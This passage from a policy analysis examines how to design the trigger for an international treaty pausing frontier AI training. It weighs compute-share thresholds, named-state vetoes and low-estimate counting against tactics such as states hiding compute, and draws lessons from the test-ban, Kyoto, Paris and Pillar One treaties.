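Some states with little compute can do much more for a pause than they could with their current holdings alone. A state with spare power could host other states' chips. A gigawatt can run about 7.5 units, not counting cooling. Suppose A, B and C have signed, and A moves 7.5 units to a small state outside the agreement. Coverage by location would fall from 82% to 74.5%. If the small state had also signed, coverage would stay at 82.4% after the move, and the host would have a duty to stop frontier training at the site.

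Other small holders control supplies. The Netherlands has a small share of the world's compute, but it could stop sales of ASML's lithography machines to non-signatories. A state that exports electricity could cut off power to a neighbour's data centres. Others could host the trusted servers that check where chips are. These servers work best near the chips, and rivals may be more willing to accept them on neutral ground.

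Small states also lend legitimacy. A ban on selling chips to non-signatories looks less like a cartel of rich countries if a hundred states support it, and it is harder to evade if fewer states can act as middlemen. But the whaling moratorium shows how much legitimacy depends on the states that have something to give up. Dippel cites evidence that the threat of trade restrictions and lost fishing access kept some whaling states in the Commission, though Japan eventually left.

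### A test for a signature's worth

A treaty body could assess a new signer by how much compute it holds, how much more it could host within a year, how much new compute it could prevent non-signatories from getting in that time, and whether it has laws against frontier training and inspectors able to enforce them. The first three can be measured in units of compute. A signature adds no restraint until the signer has both the laws and the inspectors.

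The figures in the table are invented, except for the 7.5 units that a gigawatt can run. Once A, B and C have signed, outsiders hold 18 units and would add 28.8 in a year if their holdings grew 2.6-fold. The equipment maker is assumed to supply a quarter of that growth.

| Signer | Holds | Could host | Could keep from outsiders | Laws and inspections in force | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 12 | 3 | 0 | Yes | 15 |
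| Small state with a spare gigawatt | 0.4 | 7.5 | 0 | Yes | 7.9 |
| The same state before it passes any law | 0.4 | 7.5 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Maker of chip equipment | 0.4 | 0 | 7.2 | Yes | 7.6 |
| State with a few chips and nothing else | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.4 |

These totals give only a rough ranking, because a chip that has stopped training is worth more than one that might have arrived later. They shouldn't go into the coverage formula, which would count 7.5 unbuilt units as paused.

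A signature's worth also depends on who else has signed. If ten states could host A's chips and only one has joined, A can use the other nine. If two countries make the same part and one refuses to sell it to outsiders, the outsiders can buy from the other. The treaty body should therefore assess possible hosts and rival suppliers as groups. A sponsor that really wants a strong pause should try to recruit every member of a group.

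States could exaggerate their answers, most easily about hosting, since announcing a data centre costs almost nothing. When judging hosting, the treaty body should therefore count only electricity capacity that is already available or under construction. For the fourth question, it should look for a law in force, an agency with the right to enter data centres, and at least one completed inspection.

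If a treaty combines a head count with a compute threshold, the test could decide which signatures count towards the head count. With a minimum worth of 1 unit, the host, the equipment maker and C would count, but a state with only 0.4 units would not. Small states may resent this, and their support helps make the pause legitimate. They should still be able to join, speak and receive any benefits on the same terms as other members, even if their signatures don't count towards triggering the pause.

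## Assembling a trigger and testing it against each tactic

A named-state trigger, which starts the pause once specific states have signed, is the hardest to tamper with but the easiest to block. If A and B must both sign, misreporting compute can't start or delay the pause, but either state can prevent it by not signing. The other designs give fewer states a veto, or give them a weaker one, but are easier to manipulate.

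### Six designs against five tactics

The table uses the running example. Figures for an early start assume that A, B and the twenty small states have signed and hold 78 of the world's 100 units. Figures for a delay or an early end assume that A, B and C have signed and hold 82. "No effect" refers only to the count, not to how well the pause works afterwards. The combination requires A and B to sign and coverage to reach 80% even on cautious estimates. For two years after chips move, it also counts them as belonging to the state they left.

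| Design | Signatory hides compute | Non-signatory hides compute | State exaggerates a rival | Compute moves to an outsider | Sponsor recruits token signers | Can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head count, 15 of 24 | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | 14 small states and A start it | Nobody |
| Share by territory, 80% | Over 10 units delay it | 2.5 units start it | Over 2.5 units delay it | Over 2 units delay or end it | Each adds only 0.4 units | A |
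| Share by company's home state, 80% | Over 10 units delay it | 2.5 units start it | Over 2.5 units delay it | Shipping has no effect; selling over 2 units delays or ends it | A company that re-registers 2 units in one starts it | A |
| Named states, A and B | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | A, B |
| Ceiling, under 20 units outside | No effect | Just over 2 units start it | 2 units delay it | 2 units delay or end it | Each removes only 0.4 units | A, B |
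| Combination | Can delay a narrow pass | 7.8 units start it | Can delay a narrow pass | No effect for two years | Each adds only 0.4 units | A, B |

A trigger that counts states does not depend on their compute, so recruitment is the only one of these tactics that works against it. No state can block it alone, because any 15 of the 24 states are enough to activate it.

A share trigger based on territory is vulnerable to every tactic except recruitment, because a small state adds only the compute it agrees to pause. State A can block the trigger by itself, and State B can block it if any other state also stays out.

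Counting by the home state of the controlling company gives the same results for hiding and exaggeration. Shipping chips to D has no effect, because a company from A still owns them, but that company could sell them to a buyer in D or move its headquarters there. The rule also gives token signers a new use. If a company from D that controls 2 units re-registers in a small signatory, coverage rises from 78% to 80% and the pause starts, even though the chips are still in D and the small state can't switch them off.

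A named-state trigger has another weakness besides its vetoes. A and B hold only 70 units, so the pause could start with 30 units still free to train. The tactics in the table could then weaken the pause without affecting the trigger. B could hide all its chips, and A could ship chips to D.

A ceiling depends only on outsiders' compute, and it also gives B a veto, because it requires outsiders to hold fewer than 20 units and B alone holds 20.

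### Four treaties and their vetoes

Four treaties from outside AI show how much the choice of condition matters. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would prohibit all nuclear test explosions. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement limit greenhouse gases. The Pillar One convention would have let countries tax some of the profits that large multinationals make from customers there.

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Could block it alone | Result |
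|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1996 | 44 named states | Each of the 44 | Not in force after 30 years |
| Kyoto, 1997 | 55 states, with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Nobody at first, then Russia | In force after seven years |
| Paris, 2015 | 55 parties, with 55% of global emissions | Nobody | In force after eleven months |
| Pillar One, 2023 | 30 states, with 600 of about 1,000 points | United States | Never in force |

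The test ban's negotiators argued for two years over which states to name. As Diallo recounts, Britain, France and Russia wanted every state with nuclear weapons, or close to having them, to ratify before the treaty took effect. Japan and Australia preferred to require a simple number of ratifications, because each named state would get a veto and India seemed likely to use one. The United States proposed that once the nuclear-weapon states had ratified, the parties could meet and revise the remaining conditions. The other four recognised nuclear powers rejected this. The chairman finally proposed a list of 44 states that had nuclear reactors, with regular conferences if the treaty was not in force after three years.

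Japan and Australia were right to worry, because the treaty has 179 parties but still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, and that India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 to 48 in 1999, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association, so the treaty is now further from taking effect than it was four years ago. A declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, more than 29 years after the treaty opened for signature, could only express regret and urge the nine to ratify.

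The treaty has still been useful. States have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The treaty isn't the only reason for the decline, since the United States had already stopped testing in 1992. But its preparatory commission has spent 20 years building a system that can detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. An AI treaty could likewise start its chip register and inspections immediately, and only the halt in training would have to wait for the trigger.

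Kyoto shows how one state's refusal can give another a veto. The United States accounted for about 36% of the emissions in the count and Russia for about 17%. The other countries together had less than 47%, so they needed one of the two to reach 55%. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia.

Russia used this position to bargain. Later in 2001 it obtained a much larger allowance for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin linked the deal to faster progress on Kyoto. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Russia didn't have to falsify emissions figures. It also benefited from the fixed base year, because its emissions had fallen by roughly a third since 1990 while its weight in the count stayed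 the same. Fixed figures can therefore preserve the veto of a state whose real share has shrunk.

For Paris, the UN climate secretariat published a table of every party's share of global emissions. China had about 20% and the United States about 18%, so the other parties could have reached the 55% threshold even if both had stayed out. The data were old, with China's figure dating from 2005 and India's from 2000, but no state could change the count by revising its own figure. Paris also took effect quickly because it let each country set its own target, whereas a treaty that stops frontier training requires much more of its parties.

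No share trigger for an AI pause can distribute vetoes as evenly as the Paris Agreement's emissions threshold did. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the United States holds 72% of the world's AI compute. If so, all other states together hold 28%, and any threshold above that gives the United States a veto. Above that level, drafters can decide only whether other states get a veto too.

The Pillar One convention gave a similar veto to the United States. According to the OECD, the group of mostly wealthy countries that drew it up, the convention needed ratification by 30 states that were home to at least 60% of the parent companies it would initially cover. The text gave states points for these companies and required 600, according to the tax information site OECD Pillars. The United States had 486, so all other states together were at least 86 points short.

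This was a share trigger based on companies' home states, with the shares fixed in advance. No state could manipulate the count, but the convention failed. The United States could ratify it only with a two-thirds majority in the Senate. In May 2026 Kenneth Kies, a senior Treasury official, called the plan "dead", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Has No Timetable for New Plan on Digital Taxes, Treasury Says* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *TAX TAKE*, a law firm's newsletter, reports that the countries involved have committed to a new dialogue rather than trying to revive the convention.

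The points were based on the number of parent companies, not on their profits. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, cites a congressional estimate that American multinationals would generate about 70% of the profits to be reallocated. If the points had been based on profits, the United States could have blocked any threshold above about 30%. The choice of unit for compute could likewise give a state a veto or take one away.

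Under Pillar One, once enough states had ratified, they could decide together when the convention would take effect. This rule would be worth copying in a pause treaty because it would give signatories time to check the figures again, but a reluctant signatory could also use it to stall. The treaty should therefore set a default starting date that applies unless the signatories find an error.

### How high to set the threshold

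A higher threshold leaves less compute outside the pause but makes it less likely that the pause will ever start. Kohnz modelled this trade-off for pollution in *Ratification quotas in international agreements* (2006). Each of *N* countries chooses whether to pollute. Polluting gives a country a low or high private benefit and costs every country 1, for a total of *N*. Before any country knows its own benefit, the countries agree on how many must ratify. Each then learns its benefit and decides whether to ratify.

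If even the high benefit is smaller than *N*, every country prefers a universal ban to universal pollution. The best quota is then 100%, because any country that refuses to ratify keeps the agreement from taking effect. If the high benefit is larger than *N*, countries with that benefit will never join. The best quota is then the lowest one at which the other countries still want to ratify.

Kohnz gives an example with seven countries, each equally likely to have a high or a low benefit, where the low benefit is 4. The best quota is six, but the chance that at least six countries have a low benefit is only about 6%, so the agreement will probably fail. A quota of five would raise that chance to 23% if every low-benefit country still ratified, but each would then be tempted to leave ratification to the others. With a quota of seven, the chance is below 1%.

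The running example can fall into either case, depending on how much A gains per unit paused. A gains 0.7, so a pause by all 24 states would leave it 20 ahead, and a very high threshold could work. If A gained only 0.4, it would lose 10 even from a universal pause, so it would never sign. No trigger that requires A's participation could then succeed, and raising the threshold would make things worse.

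Kohnz assumes that countries are the same size, keep their promises and make no payments to each other, so the model can't be used to set a percentage for a real treaty. In the model, though, when high-benefit countries will never join, the expected result is worse if countries ratify one after another than if they all decide at once, because earlier decisions reveal information that can lead later countries to stay out. A pause treaty could therefore ask the largest holders to deposit their ratifications on the same day.

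*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) tested what happens when people choose the threshold themselves. The 72 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of six. In each round, the group voted on how many members had to join an agreement for it to take effect, and the number with the most votes won. Members then decided whether to join and could see what the others had done. Everyone started the round with 10. Joining cost 10 if the agreement took effect, and each contribution paid about 4.5 to everyone in the group, including those who stayed out.

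In half the groups, every contribution brought a benefit, so the group did best if all six members joined. In the other half, only the first three contributions brought a benefit, so the group did best if three members joined and three stayed out.

| Result | All six needed | Three enough |
|---|---|---|
| Group chose the best threshold | 72% of rounds | 49% of rounds |
| Enough people joined after the group chose it | 95% of those rounds | 47.5% of those rounds |
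| An agreement of any size took effect | 85% of rounds | 47.5% of rounds |
| Group earnings, as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When an agreement needed only three members to take effect, many people deliberately blocked it. In the version with equal payoffs, the third person to join would have received 13.5, while the three outsiders would have received 23.5. If that person's refusal made the agreement fail, everyone got 10. The group chose a threshold of three 59 times and fell short of it 31 times. In 18 of those failures, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold.

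McEvoy and colleagues think that the blockers disliked ending up worse off than the people who stayed out. Because the groups stayed together between rounds, some blockers may also have hoped to make others join in the next one. Governments may behave differently from people playing for small sums, but they complain about rivals that gain from other countries' sacrifices. C might refuse to join A and B, even though it would gain from joining, because D would gain more by doing nothing. A higher threshold would reduce this resentment by bringing D in, but would give D more power to block. Trade limits on outsiders could reduce D's advantage without giving it a veto.

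### Counting with the lowest estimate

Measurement errors make an 80% threshold less protective than it looks. A low-estimate test deals with this by comparing the lowest plausible figure for signatories' compute with the highest plausible figure for compute outside. Let *S* and *N* be the best estimates of signatories' and non-signatories' compute, and let *a* and *b* be the possible errors in each. Then

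low-estimate coverage = *S*(1 − *a*) / (*S*(1 − *a*) + *N*(1 + *b*))

Suppose the true figure could be 5% below the estimate for signatories, and 30% above it for outsiders because inspectors can't enter their data centres. With A, B and C signed, the test counts 77.9 units inside and 23.4 outside. Coverage falls from 82% to about 77%, so the pause doesn't start. If D also signs, the test counts 87.4 units inside and 10.4 outside. Coverage falls only from 92% to about 89%, so the pause starts.

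The better the estimates of outsiders' compute, the less extra coverage the test demands. The table keeps the possible error for signatories at 5%.

| Possible error in outsiders' figure | Best-estimate coverage needed for 80% on the test |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82.2% |
| 30% | 84.6% |
| 60% | 87.1% |
| 100% | 89.4% |

With a 30% error, A, B and C can start the pause without D if seven small states join them, which would raise best-estimate coverage to 84.8%, just enough. But no combination of states can replace B, because all the others together hold only 80 units. With these error margins, a pause by the United States and China would cover about 82% by Epoch AI's estimates, but it could not start until states with another 2.6% had joined.

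The test makes it much harder to start the pause too early. If A, B and the small states have signed, C and D would have to hide 7.8 of their 22 units instead of 2.5. The signatories could also start the pause by inflating their own figures, but they would have to invent 42 units instead of 10.

The low-estimate test also makes the pause easier to delay. Suppose A, B, C and eight small states have signed, which puts 85.2 units of compute inside the agreement and 14.8 outside. Under an ordinary 80% trigger, A would have to exaggerate outsiders' compute by more than 6.5 units to prevent the pause from starting. Under the low-estimate test, A only has to convince others that D might have more chips, enough to raise the highest plausible figure for outsiders' compute by about 1 unit.

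The test changes D's incentives too. If D wants its rivals to pause, it can still lie about its compute, but it can also help by proving how much it has. Suppose inspectors confirm that D has exactly 10 units, so the 30% error applies only to the small outsiders. A, B and C then need two small states instead of seven. If D wants no pause, it can refuse all access to keep the highest estimate from falling.

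The challenge procedure for claims about a rival is therefore more important under this test. The treaty could also set the normal error margin for outsiders at 30% and require a large majority of the panel to widen it. This would stop A from adding another 5% at every count. But if the true error were above 30%, the pause could start with too much compute in outsiders' hands.

### An order for drafting

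Negotiators should settle the percentage after the other rules, because those rules can change coverage by several points. They may want to settle it first because it is the simplest number to announce.

1. Choose the unit of compute and the date for which every state reports.
2. Choose the attribution rule.
3. Start the register, inspections and transfer ban when states sign, without waiting for the pause.
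4. Agree on how the panel will set estimates, error margins and deadlines for challenges.
5. Set the threshold, using trial counts under the rules already agreed.
6. List every state that could block the pause at that threshold, alone or with one other state. If the list includes a state that nobody expects to sign, lower the threshold or plan for its refusal.
7. Write the rules for ending the pause, leaving it and breaking a deadlock.

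Trial counts show each state how much weight it will have, so a state that finds it is pivotal can ask for more in return for signing. But states will calculate their weight anyway, and drafters who skip trial counts might give a state a veto by accident.

### A combined trigger

A trigger for the running example could combine five rules:

- A and B must both sign. A state leaves this list if its share of world compute falls below 10%.
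- Low-estimate coverage must be at least 80%. A data centre counts towards the state where it stands, and counts as covered only if that state must stop everyone from doing frontier training there.
- Chips that leave a signatory count towards that state for two years. New chips sent directly abroad count towards the home state of the company that ordered them.
- Once the pause starts, it lapses only if coverage is below 80% even when the panel uses the highest plausible figure for signatories and the lowest for outsiders.
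- If the pause hasn't started after three years, the states that have signed can waive any condition, but only if they all agree.

Naming A and B adds no new vetoes at first, because the low-estimate test already requires both, but it does prevent one large fraud. Without this rule, if every state except B had signed, B could hide 5.4 of its 20 units, cause the test to be met, and start a pause that didn't bind it. The 10% rule keeps a state's veto from outlasting its importance, as Russia's did under Kyoto. Naming only two states also fits Scher and colleagues' view that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states.

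The table compares this trigger with an ordinary 80% share trigger based on territory. The signatories are A, B and the small states in the early-start case, and A, B, C and eight small states in the delay and early-end cases.

| Tactic | Units needed under an ordinary share trigger | Units needed under the combined trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders hide compute to start the pause early | 2.5 | 7.8 |
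| Signatories invent compute to start it early | 10 | 42 |
| Signatory hides compute to delay it | Over 26 | Over 4 |
| Signatory exaggerates outsiders to delay it | Over 6.5 | About 1 |
| Signatory moves compute to delay it | Over 5 | No effect for two years |
| Signatory hides compute to end it | Over 26 | Over 45 |
| Signatory exaggerates outsiders to end it | Over 6.5 | About 12 |
| Signatory moves compute to end it | Over 5 | No effect for two years, then about 12.5 |
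| Sponsor recruits small states to start it early | 0.4 per state | 0.4 per state |

The combined trigger is harder to set off falsely and harder to end, but much easier to delay. This trade is reasonable if a wrongly started pause would do more harm than a few months' wait. If the danger from AI is growing quickly, the delay could do more harm, and drafters should use narrower error margins.

When coverage is close to the threshold, exaggeration is the tactic this trigger resists least. Even if the panel rejects A's claim before the next count, the pause starts three months late. More signatures make the tactic much harder to use. With A, B, C and D signed, A would have to add over 11 units to the estimate for small states that hold only 8.

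The rule for ending the pause protects the pause from A but protects B and C less. With the same error margins, the pause would continue until best-estimate coverage fell below about 73%. B and C therefore still need the separate right to leave if another signatory moves its compute out. The trigger still counts any chips that a local partner orders for a company from A as D's.

Secret training is mostly a problem for inspectors rather than for the trigger's design. In the case with eight small states, the pause would still begin if B hid about 4 of its 20 units. If D had also signed, the count could meet the threshold even with all 20 of B's units hidden.

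D can also stay outside without breaking any rule. Once A, B and C have signed, D could pay seven small states a total of 0.84 to cover their net losses and reach the required number of signatories. D would then receive 59.4 from a pause of 84.8 units, compared with 56.4 if it also joined. The seven signatures and the coverage would be genuine, but D would hold 10 of the 15.2 units still free to train. Drafters could prevent this by requiring that no outsider hold more than 5 units, but that would give both C and D a veto.

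No counting rule can make A sign. After three years without A, the other signatories could agree to waive its signature and the 80% threshold. If all 23 took part, they would pause 50 units while A kept training on the other 50. B would still gain 15 under the invented payoffs, but those leave out the lead A would build during the pause.
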